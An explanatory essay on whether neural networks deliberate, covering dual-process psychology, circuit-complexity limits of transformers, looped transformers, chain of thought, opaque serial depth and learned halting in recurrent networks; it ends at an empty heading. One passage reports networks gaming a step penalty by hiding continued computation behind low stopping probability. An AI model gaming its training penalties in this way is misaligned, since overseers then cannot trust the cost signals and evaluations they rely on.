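# Can neural networks deliberate? Recurrent and modular architectures, and what test-time reasoning shows

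## What would it mean for a neural network to deliberate?

To deliberate is to reach a conclusion or decision by working through considerations in several steps. People do it only some of the time. A woman who meets a friend at a station recognises the friend's face at once and could not say how. But if she is driving home and finds that flood water has closed her usual bridge, she has to deliberate. Another bridge to the north would add twenty-five minutes to the trip. She could take a ferry instead, but the last one leaves at six, so she has to estimate whether she can reach the landing in time.

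Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and language models, became good at tasks like the first well before tasks like the second. Whether any of them now deliberates, or only computes for longer, depends on what happens between the input and the answer. Psychologists have argued over the same question in people for about fifty years, and machine-learning researchers took their vocabulary, including its faults, from that argument.

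### Two kinds of thinking in people

Dual-process theory holds that human thought involves both quick, intuitive processing and slow, reflective processing. The best-known version comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He sets a photograph of an angry woman beside the problem 17 × 24. A reader sees the anger without trying, but has to work out the product by recalling the method, following its steps in order, and holding one intermediate result (such as 17 × 20 = 340) in memory while computing the next (17 × 4 = 68), before adding the two to get 408. Kahneman attributes the first kind of thinking to "System 1", which runs automatically and with little effort, and the second to "System 2", which directs attention to mental work that needs it. He calls the two systems useful fictions, and uses "System 2 calculates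 products" as shorthand to describe mental arithmetic, not to explain it.

He took the labels from Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and Stanovich has since given them up. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) use "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing instead, because "system" wrongly suggests two specific places in the brain. Older accounts describe reflective thought as slow, conscious, rule-based, abstract and usually correct, but Evans and Stanovich treat these as, at most, features that tend to accompany it. They define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory, the small store that holds material while people use it, and by "cognitive decoupling". Decoupling means holding a supposition apart from what one believes in order to ask what would follow from it. The driver does this when she imagines taking the ferry without believing that she is on it.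 Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run when triggered.

Their best evidence comes from experiments that interfere with only one kind of processing. In a classic task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. They accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion (that some addictive things are not cigarettes) 71% of the time, but a valid argument with an unbelievable one (that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional) only 56% of the time. Time pressure, or a second task that fills working memory, makes people's answers depend less on logic and more on belief. If the interference only made the task harder, we would expect more random guessing instead.

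Critics object that the features attributed to the two systems do not reliably occur together. The psychologists Keren and Schul, as summarised in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), point out that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents springs to mind, but the correct answer is five. David Melnikoff and John Bargh, quoted in the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, argue that this first response is both uncontrollable and intentional, because people cannot stop it from coming to mind, yet it comes only if they intend to solve the problem. In *Hoist by its own petard*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2023) conclude that the two systems do not exist.

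I think a finding that slow thinking does not make right answers more likely would be at least as damaging as the conceptual point.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, collects results of that kind. In one design, participants answer immediately, under time pressure and while memorising something else, and then answer again without a time limit. Those who end up right were mostly right the first time. In one of the largest studies, restricting deliberation across a range of such puzzles lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys grants that experimenters cannot be sure they prevented all deliberation in the first answer, and he keeps the distinction between intuitive and deliberate processing. But he rejects the idea that there are certain answers intuition cannot produce.

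Evans and Stanovich can accept much of this, since they never made speed or correctness part of the definition. The dispute still matters for machines, because if even people can be slow or correct without deliberating, a network that runs for a long time or gets hard questions right may not be deliberating either. To tell whether it is, we have to look for particular features of its processing.

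### Five marks of deliberation

The driver's thinking has five features that can serve as marks of deliberation:

1. Dependent steps: later steps use the results of earlier ones. She can tell whether she will catch the ferry only after estimating the drive to the landing.
2. Compared alternatives: the system represents more than one option and weighs them. She sets the ferry's arrival time against the northern bridge's.
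3. Revision: the system can give up a provisional conclusion. She settles on the ferry, remembers that it does not run on Sundays, and drops the plan.
4. Self-governed duration: the system governs how long it continues. She stops once one route is plainly better and goes on if the two are close.
5. Concluding for reasons: the system draws its conclusion because of the reasons for it. She takes the bridge because it is quicker, and did not pick it from habit and do the sums afterwards.

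The first three fit Evans and Stanovich's account closely, since intermediate results need working memory, and weighing or abandoning an option requires holding it as a supposition. The fourth has given psychologists more trouble. On an older view, reflective thought starts when it detects a clash between the intuitive answer and the reflective one, but that requires having the reflective answer already. De Neys proposes that intuitions compete, and that uncertainty between them controls the start and the stop. If two intuitions have strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1, uncertainty is

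U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation lasts for as long as U stays above a threshold. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, U is 0.9. If thinking then weakens the second intuition to 0.2, U falls to 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.5 deliberation ends. This is a working model, and the numbers here are only an illustration, but it shows that a stopping rule need not involve an inner supervisor.

People can satisfy the first four marks and fail the fifth. In a task devised by Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and participants must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only about 10% correctly choose A and 7. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them, and then cite logic to explain their choice. Even a long, orderly explanation may have played no part in producing the choice.

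Experiments can test the first four marks in a network. A researcher can alter an intermediate result and see whether later steps change, look for traces of rejected options, watch for a changed answer, or check whether harder problems get more steps. Experiments can also partly address the fifth mark by showing whether a stated consideration affected the answer. But philosophers disagree about whether causing an answer is enough to make a state a reason on which the system acts.

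### What happens inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A photograph, for example, enters as a list of numbers, or vector. A layer multiplies the entries of the vector by its weights (the adjustable numbers), adds up the products in many different combinations, and puts each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is a new vector, which goes to the next layer. With three layers, and leaving out some details:

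h₁ = f(W₁x), h₂ = f(W₂h₁), y = W₃h₂

The input is x, each W is a table of weights, f is the simple function, and y is the output, such as a score for each of a thousand names. The vectors h₁ and h₂ are hidden states. One run from x to y is a forward pass. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The weights normally stay fixed after training.

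Even this small network has dependent steps, since h₂ depends on h₁, so the first mark is weak evidence of deliberation by itself. The network lacks self-governed duration because it is built to apply three layers to every photograph, easy or hard.

A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and feeds its hidden state back in:

hₜ = f(Whₜ₋₁ + Vx)

where t counts the steps and V is a second table of weights, for the input. Nothing in the formula fixes how many steps there are. Someone, or some learned rule, has to supply the number.

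Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all are transformers, a design from 2017 that combines ordinary layers with attention. For each position in a text, attention computes how relevant other positions are and mixes in their vectors in proportion. In "the driver missed the ferry because it left early", the vector at "it" can draw heavily on the vector at "ferry". One forward pass yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

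Models first learn to predict the next token of existing text. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and similar attempts become more likely. Some systems consist of modules, which are parts with their own weights and roles that exchange only limited information.

### System 2 as an engineering goal

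In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (training networks with many layers), gave a lecture called *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to his abstract, past progress had come mostly on perception and other tasks that people do intuitively. He wanted networks that could reason, plan and capture cause and effect. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reports that he compared driving through a familiar neighbourhood, where one can chat to passengers, with finding the way through an unknown one, a contrast similar to the closed bridge. He doubted that larger networks and more data would be enough, but he did not want to return to hand-written rules. He saw attention as a key ingredient because it can focus computation on a few concepts at a time, and he also favoured modular designs.

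This made System 2 a goal for deep learning, but it kept the old grouping of properties. *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2021), the slides for a later lecture, lists System 2 as slow, logical, sequential, conscious and linguistic. Evans and Stanovich had argued eight years earlier that such properties need not occur together. The grouping may do no harm as a direction for research, but it is hard to use as a test, since a machine can have some of the properties and lack the rest.

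Later authors use "System 2" to mean different things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's direct answer as System 1 and step-by-step methods as System 2. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) uses "System 2 Thinking" as an umbrella term that includes test-time compute, the computation a system uses on a question after training, and says the term is not meant to equate this with the full human capacity. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) denies that reasoning models have a System 2 at all, arguing that more output from the same generator cannot provide an exact check on each step. It accepts that people may not meet this strict standard either.

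### Where the extra steps can go

Designers can add steps in three places. One is inside the network, by running some of its layers again before it gives an output. A transformer that does this is called a looped transformer. In the closed-bridge example, the estimated drive to the ferry would exist only as a pattern of numbers in the hidden state, which the same layers would take as input on their next pass. An observer would need special methods to find the estimate there.

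Another place is the text the model writes. A language model can write "the drive to the landing takes thirty minutes" before it answers, and those tokens become input to every later forward pass. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought, and they call a model trained to write a long one before answering, usually with reinforcement learning, a reasoning model. Each pass uses a fixed number of layers, but the number of passes varies because the model also produces the token that ends the text. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) notes that "model-free" learning, which reinforces whatever earned a reward without planning ahead, looks like a System 1 process, yet something like System 2 thinking emerged when researchers applied it to mathematics problems. This would be unsurprising under the account in *A Theory of Appropriateness That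 Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), which treats deliberation as a learned habit of producing long chains of thought, with no separate system behind it.

The steps can also happen outside the network, in a search procedure. An ordinary program uses the network to suggest promising options, follows each some way ahead, uses the network to score the results, and picks the best. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go-playing system, worked broadly like this. For the driver's problem, the program would keep a list of routes and extend the most promising one until it reached home or a dead end. Comparison and revision are easy to find in such a system because a programmer wrote them in. Whether they count as the network's own depends on whether the search program is considered part of the network.

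## Why does a fixed number of layers limit what a network can work out?

A forward pass through a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, so designers look for places to put extra steps. The length of the longest sequence of dependent steps is the network's serial depth. Operations that run in parallel do not add to it, so a network with billions of weights can do an enormous amount of arithmetic and still be shallow.

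A fixed number of layers does little to limit some tasks. If eight people each hold a number and want the total, one of them could add the numbers one at a time, which takes seven additions in a row. But they could also add in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two, which takes three rounds.

The driver with the flooded bridge would find it harder to divide up her work, because her steps depend on one another. A passenger could work out in advance, for every possible driving time, whether she would catch the ferry. In principle, extra width can always replace depth in this way, but the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. A table covering every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ rows.

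### What shallow circuits can do

Computer scientists study this trade-off with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple operations, called gates, wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least a fixed number of them are ones. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Their size may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

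This class includes multiplication of whole numbers of any length. People need several steps to multiply 17 by 24, but a wide enough circuit can multiply much longer numbers at a fixed depth. The effort a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to the serial depth it needs.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that, for an input of n tokens, every number in the network has at most a constant multiple of log n bits. That is enough to identify any position in the text, but not to store a long text in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation had assumed unlimited precision. The result covers only networks that answer at once, without reading back their own output. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to processing all tokens in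 parallel, which also makes transformers quick to train, and they suspect that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so the exact precision matters less than it might seem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still tend to put transformers that write no intermediate text inside TC⁰.

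One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ starts with five cups in a row and a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them. The task is to say where every cup ends up. A person would keep track of the order after each instruction. Mathematicians call this composing permutations, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that theorists widely conjecture that it is outside TC⁰ for five objects. Nobody has proved it. If some family of fixed-depth threshold circuits could do it, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class whose circuits use two-input gates and get deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in NC¹ would then have a fixed-depth solution, which most theorists find hard to believe. Solving systems of linear equations is also outside TC⁰ if a similar unproven assumption holds.

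Li and colleagues also considered transformers with coarser numbers, which use a constant number of bits and are rounded after every operation. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) reports that they placed these transformers in AC⁰, a smaller class whose gates compute only "and", "or" and "not". Composing permutations of five objects is provably outside AC⁰, so the limit is certain for these transformers rather than probable.

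These theorems concern exact answers on inputs that grow without limit. A particular network may still get every short input right.

### Following sixteen pointers

Suppose each entry in a numbered list holds the number of another entry. Someone who follows these pointers from entry 1 might find 9 there, go to entry 9 and find 4, then go to entry 4 and find 12. Working out where they will be after 16 hops takes 16 steps if they take one hop at a time, and each step depends on the one before.

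A faster method is possible if every entry can update at the same time. In the first round, each entry replaces its number with the number in the entry it points to. Entry 1 replaces its 9 with 4, and at the same moment entry 9 replaces its 4 with 12. Every entry now holds the place two hops away. The second round extends this to four hops, the third to eight and the fourth to sixteen, so four rounds are enough.

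To achieve this saving, the method makes 4,000 lookups instead of 16 in a list of 1,000 entries, and most of them turn out to be irrelevant to the question. The second round also still depends on the results of the first.

Attention suits such lookups because the position for entry 1 can attend to the position for entry 9 and copy the information there. As a simplification, suppose that one layer can perform one round. Four layers then complete 16 hops, which is only halfway if the question requires 32. A looped transformer can run the same layer a fifth time. A model that writes a chain of thought can make one hop, write down the resulting number, read it on the next pass, and hop again.

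| Pointers to follow | Fixed stack of four layers | Looped layer | Written chain, one hop per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | reaches the end | 4 loops | 16 tokens |
| 32 | stops at hop 16 | 5 loops | 32 tokens |
| 1,024 | stops at hop 16 | 10 loops | 1,024 tokens |
| 1,048,576 | stops at hop 16 | 20 loops | 1,048,576 tokens |

If the writer uses all four layers on each pass, it covers 16 hops per token and needs only 64 tokens for 1,024 hops. But doubling the number of hops still doubles the number of tokens, while the looped network needs only one more loop.

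A fixed stack probably can't use a cleverer method than doubling, because the cup problem can be rewritten as a pointer problem. Each instruction gets five entries, one for each place in the row, and each entry points to the place where that instruction sends the cup there. Following the pointers from the first instruction to the last shows where a cup ends up. So if a fixed-depth network could follow pointers through lists of any length, it could also track the cups.

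### More loops or more text

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can track the cups, and can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of links, if its number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. To find paths, the transformer first records which pairs of points are directly linked. It then finds paths of up to two links, four links, eight links and so on, doubling the limit each time. A path of up to eight links joins A to B if A can reach some midpoint in up to four links and that midpoint can reach B in up to four more.

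This takes two layers per round and 18 others, so 16 points need 26 layers. By the same count, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers could handle any network of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers could handle up to 2.1 billion, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space. That is 4,096 tokens for 16 points, about a billion for 1,024 points, and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so at the largest size a transformer would run out of room for tokens long before it ran out of layers.

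They also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers remains in TC⁰ even when its width grows as any fixed power of the input length, so width alone does not help much. Doubling does not work for every problem either. If a widely held conjecture is true, a logarithmic number of loops is too few to solve systems of linear equations.

Writing out intermediate steps is another way for a transformer to solve problems outside TC⁰. According to the same survey, Feng and colleagues (2023) constructed fixed-depth transformers that use a chain of thought to evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then showed how the gain depends on the number of tokens. In their proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a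 time on a tape. Each token the transformer writes corresponds to one step of the machine, and the transformer uses attention over earlier tokens to reconstruct what is on the tape.

If the number of intermediate tokens is proportional to the input length, the transformer can track the cups. If it grows with the square of the input length, the transformer can decide whether a path connects two points. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some fixed power of that length. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. In Li and colleagues' simpler account of the general idea, a transformer of fixed depth can perform on the order of T computations in sequence if it has T intermediate tokens.

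Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that a transformer remains in TC⁰ if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so a very short chain adds little. Logarithmic growth in the number of loops is enough for the cups, because each loop updates every position, while each new token adds only one position.

In theory, loops can also do whatever written steps can. Saunshi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that a looped transformer can simulate a chain of thought by blocking the updates it does not need. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) adds that the simulation takes no more loops than the chain has steps, and credits Giannou and colleagues (2023) with showing that looped transformers can carry out any polynomial-time computation. However, each loop takes more computation than a written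 step, because it recomputes positions that a model writing text can leave alone.

Most of these results fix the number of steps in advance as a function of the input length. The most general one lets the transformer keep writing until it produces a special token that ends the computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* explains that a transformer can then simulate any Turing machine. This theorem needs two of the five marks together, dependent steps and self-governed duration.

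### Measuring what a model could do without writing

If a problem needs more dependent steps than one forward pass contains, a standard language model has to write some of them as text, which people can read. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind turn this limit into a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate result that people can interpret. For a standard language model, they count tokens as interpretable and hidden states as opaque.

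A network's depth can be calculated by breaking the network into gates that either combine two numbers or apply a function to one. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because the gates first add two pairs and then add the two sums. Consider a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights (1) and applies its function (1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and applies its function (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), for a depth of 3. The network's total depth is 9.

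A program can do the same for a large network by looking for the longest path and stopping wherever it meets an interpretable token. The result is an upper bound, because another arrangement of gates might compute the same function with less depth, and searching them all is infeasible. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the bounds calculated by hand range from 4,490 for the smallest of four models to 11,662 for the largest.

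A model's design can affect its depth far more than its size does. In a standard transformer, every token ends one opaque path and starts another, so the depth depends mainly on the number of layers and rises only slowly with the length of the text. In a network with recurrent layers, which pass a hidden state from one token to the next, the depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Some models use latent reasoning, feeding their final hidden state back in as input instead of writing a token. Each step adds the depth of a whole forward pass, so 1,000 steps multiply the depth by 1,000. If a model can keep reading and rewriting a memory of uninterpretable vectors across conversations, its size and the length of the text do not limit the depth.

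This depends on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) offer a rule that a developer can apply before training. Tokens count as interpretable if the model first learned to use them by imitating material that people understand, and if the developer has neither added outputs without such a meaning nor altered the model to treat tokens as some other kind of data. Text that becomes garbled during later training still counts, which keeps the rule simple but means that a model with a low opaque serial depth may write reasoning that nobody can follow.

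Sheffield and colleagues also allow each gate to do more, and by their count the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 1,954. The same network had a depth of 4,490 under a different count, so neither figure is a number of reasoning steps. The model has 26 layers, and most of its depth comes from adding up long lists of products. Depth is more useful for comparing models under one convention. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and they estimate that ordinary growth in model size would double the depth only every three or four years.

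Even these comparisons can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long routines for rescaling numbers. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain hidden reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues accept that their definition is at fault here. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including its 2026 model Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. That rules out the thousandfold increase that long latent reasoning could bring, but not a doubling, which would equal several years of ordinary growth.

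### What training finds

We learn more about trained networks from theorems that set limits than from theorems that establish abilities. A limit such as TC⁰ holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove it. A proof that a looped transformer can follow pointers describes only one setting that would work, and training may never reach it.

In one test, trained transformers needed about as many layers as theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations of five objects, then measured how far into a sequence each network kept at least 95% accuracy. According to the line they fitted, doubling that distance takes about 4.8 more layers, compared with between four and eight in their theoretical constructions. A network with 6 layers handles about 23 permutations, and one with 24 layers handles about 310. Doubling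 the width of a 6-layer network adds only about seven permutations. However, they kept the best of several training runs at each size, so the experiment shows that training can find a solution of the right kind but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

Learning to find paths between points seems to depend more on the training examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) argues that a transformer learns a real algorithm for this problem only if it trains on the right data. It also cites Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the networks of points grew.

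## Can a recurrent network solve harder problems by running for longer?

Recurrent networks can solve harder versions of some puzzles by running for longer, if their training prepares them for it. A network trained on small mazes can solve mazes hundreds of squares wide by repeating the same layers thousands of times. But many networks lose a correct answer if they keep running after finding it.

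### Learning when to stop

One approach is to make stopping part of what the network learns. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit, an extra output that gives a number between 0 and 1 after every step. If hₙ is the number at step n, the network stops at the first step for which

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≥ 0.99

The final answer is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps. Each step's weight is its halting value, except that the last step gets the remainder R, which brings the weights to exactly 1. Graves also charges for time, because a network would otherwise tend to run for as long as it could. If N is the number of steps taken, training minimises

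error + τ(N + R)

where τ is the price of a step. N changes only in jumps, so training cannot reduce it gradually. R changes smoothly, and training lowers the cost by pushing R down until the network needs one step fewer.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, gave the halting unit a different meaning. In their version it outputs λₙ, the probability of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

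pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

In use, the network makes a random draw at each step, and its answer is the output of the step at which it stops. Training minimises

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + β × KL(p, prior)

where Lₙ is the error of the output at step n. The last term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior, a distribution that the designer chooses beforehand. In PonderNet's prior the chance of stopping is the same at every step, so a chance of 0.1 means 10 steps on average. The prior takes the place of a price per step, and it also keeps some probability on every possible number of steps, so that training tries them all.

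Suppose a network has to say whether a list contains an odd number of ones, and has a limit of three steps:

| Step | Output (probability of "odd") | Halting unit | Weight in Graves's method | Probability of stopping in PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In Graves's method, the running total goes from 0.2 to 0.7 to 1.3, so the network stops after the third step. That step gets a weight of 0.3, the weighted answer is 0.70, and the penalty is 3.3τ. If the second halting value were 0.8, the total would reach 1 at the second step and the network would stop there. In PonderNet, the probability of stopping at the second step is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability of stopping at the third is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, plus the 0.16 left over at the step limit, which makes 0.4. The network takes 2.2 steps on average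 and answers 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on where it stops.

Graves tested his method on this odd-or-even problem, called parity, with lists of 64 numbers. A network that took a single step was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the network learned when to stop and the penalty for each step was small, the average error fell below 5%. The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty, and Graves had no principled way to choose it.

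He also describes how networks got around a different penalty, based on the average number of steps. They put most of their stopping probability on the first step, which kept the penalty low, but continued computing. In the later steps, they produced vectors large enough to dominate the weighted average of the outputs despite their low probability. PonderNet prevents this by averaging the steps' errors instead of their outputs.

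PonderNet also did better than Graves's method on problems harder than those in training. Banino and colleagues trained both on lists of 96 numbers with up to 48 non-zero entries, then tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, while Graves's method did no better than chance. PonderNet's average number of steps rose from about three to about five, although it was given no explicit indication that the new lists were harder. This is fairly direct evidence that the network itself can control how long it runs.

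This result has been hard to reproduce on other tasks. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that a PonderNet-style rule was unstable when networks learned to add binary numbers, and often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time. A likely reason is that steps with a higher stopping probability also count for more in training, so the network's answers at those steps improve faster, which raises their stopping probability further.

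*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought learned stopping to transformers. The model is an early looped transformer with a single shared layer. Each position has its own halting unit. When a position halts, its vector stops changing, but the positions still running can read it. An ambiguous word can therefore get more steps than the words around it.

They tested it on questions about short stories, some of which require combining several facts. The network took an average of 2.3 steps per position on questions that needed one fact, 3.1 on those that needed two and 3.8 on those that needed three, with a wide spread around each average. When one network learned all 20 kinds of question, the error was 22.1% for a standard transformer, 0.47% for the Universal Transformer without learned stopping and 0.29% with it, so most of the improvement came from repeating the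 layer. Learned stopping made translation slightly worse.

### From small puzzles to large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks without a halting unit on easy problems, using a fixed number of iterations, then gave them harder problems and more iterations. Later papers call these "deep thinking" networks.

They used three tasks. In prefix sums, the network reads a string of bits and outputs, at each position, 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. In mazes, it marks the shortest path between two squares. In chess puzzles, it marks the piece to move and the square to move it to.

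After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks solved over 90% of longer strings when given enough extra iterations. Ordinary networks, which have separate weights in each layer, did not match this even with more layers. The best result from networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers was 53% on 40-bit strings. For mazes, recurrent networks trained on 9×9 grids with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. The gains in chess were modest. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 easier puzzles and tested on harder ones, but they judged difficulty by how often human players failed, which may have little to do with how many steps a puzzle needs.

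Because the networks produce an output at every iteration, we can watch the answer form. On prefix sums, the early bits became certain first and the late ones last. In one maze, the output at the fourth iteration showed two routes out of the starting square, and by the seventh only the correct one was left. In one chess puzzle, the network first gave some weight to several rook moves and a queen check, then settled on the rook.

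Schwarzschild and colleagues write that such networks "appear to deliberate on a problem until it is solved". The maze and chess outputs do look as if the networks are comparing alternatives, but a method that simply erases dead ends would also show two routes for a while, without weighing one against the other. "Until it is solved" is also an overstatement, because the researchers ran each network for many iterations and afterwards took the output with the highest confidence. In the maze example, the answer was correct for two iterations and then a few squares flipped.

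### Overthinking and how to prevent it

Past a certain number of iterations, the earlier networks got worse, and eventually their outputs made no sense. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this problem overthinking and proposed two remedies in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*.

The first, which they call recall, supplies the problem again at every iteration. In the earlier design each hidden state depends only on the last one:

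hₜ = r(hₜ₋₁)

The network sees the maze once, and after that the hidden state is its only record of the walls. Any small error in the record goes into the next iteration and may grow. With recall, the update becomes

hₜ = r(hₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the original problem, so the network can restore whatever the hidden state has lost.

The second remedy is a training method called progressive loss. The network runs for a random number of iterations, then runs for another random number starting from the result. The training algorithm adjusts the weights based only on this second run. Because the network has no reliable information about which iteration it is on, it has to learn an update that improves a partial solution at any stage, rather than one that works only at, say, the fifth iteration.

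With both remedies, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, whereas the earlier design solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, or 83% without progressive loss. On 201×201 mazes they solved 74 out of 100, and most of the failures had a single wrong pixel among more than 160,000. One 801×801 maze took 20,000 iterations, equivalent to about 100,000 layers. In chess, the remedies raised accuracy by only about four percentage points, but they stopped it from collapsing after 70 iterations.

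These networks need extra iterations partly because of how they are built. Each layer updates a position using only its immediate neighbours, and an iteration with recall has five layers, so information can move at most five places per iteration. The output for the last bit of a 512-bit string therefore cannot depend on the first bit until after about 100 iterations. This means the networks cannot use the doubling method for following pointers, however well they are trained. Distance is not the only limit, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that ordinary networks that could move information as far as their recurrent ones still failed on the longer strings.

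Bansal and colleagues also interfered with networks that had already solved a maze. When they replaced the hidden state with zeros, the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the hidden state from a different maze, a network with recall still returned to a solution of the original maze. When they moved the exit, the network corrected the path within a few iterations. This is good evidence of revision, since the network replaced an answer that no longer fitted the problem. But the revision is narrow, because the same update runs whether or not the answer is wrong, and the results can be explained without a separate check that detects errors.

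These networks also need no stopping rule. Once they reach the answer, further iterations leave it almost unchanged, so the user can simply choose a large number of iterations. This makes them more reliable than networks that must stop at the right moment, but it also means that they do not control how long they run. Penalizing late answers during training hurt performance in preliminary runs, where the networks solved about 72% of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59×59 mazes.

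### Reaching the same end from any start

A fixed point is a state that an update leaves unchanged. The rule "add 1 and halve the result" has a fixed point at 1. Repeating it from 9 gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on, and repeating it from 0 gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, with both sequences approaching 1. The rule "add 1" has no fixed point, and its result depends on the starting number and how many times the rule is applied.

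Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, suggested that this difference explains which networks benefit from extra iterations. They call a network path independent if it ends up behaving the same way on a given problem whatever its starting state. To measure this, they run the network on two problems, then rerun it on each problem from the other's final hidden state. They score how closely each problem's new final state matches its original one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

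A network with a score of 1.00 solved every 13×13 maze, and one with a score of 0.32 reached 87% accuracy. Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would mislead the networks. They found states that reduced the second network's accuracy to zero, but none that lowered the first's. A similar pair of networks for prefix sums showed the same pattern.

Path independence and accuracy might be correlated only because good training produces both. To test this, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with random starting states or random numbers of iterations. Path independence rose, and so did accuracy on longer strings. When they penalized path independence instead, both fell. These results make a causal link much more likely, at least for prefix sums.

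Some networks gave correct answers even though their hidden state ended in a repeating cycle rather than settling on one value. Path independence also predicted which individual answers were right, so a user could run a network from several starting states and distrust any answer that varied.

### The small puzzle solvers of 2025

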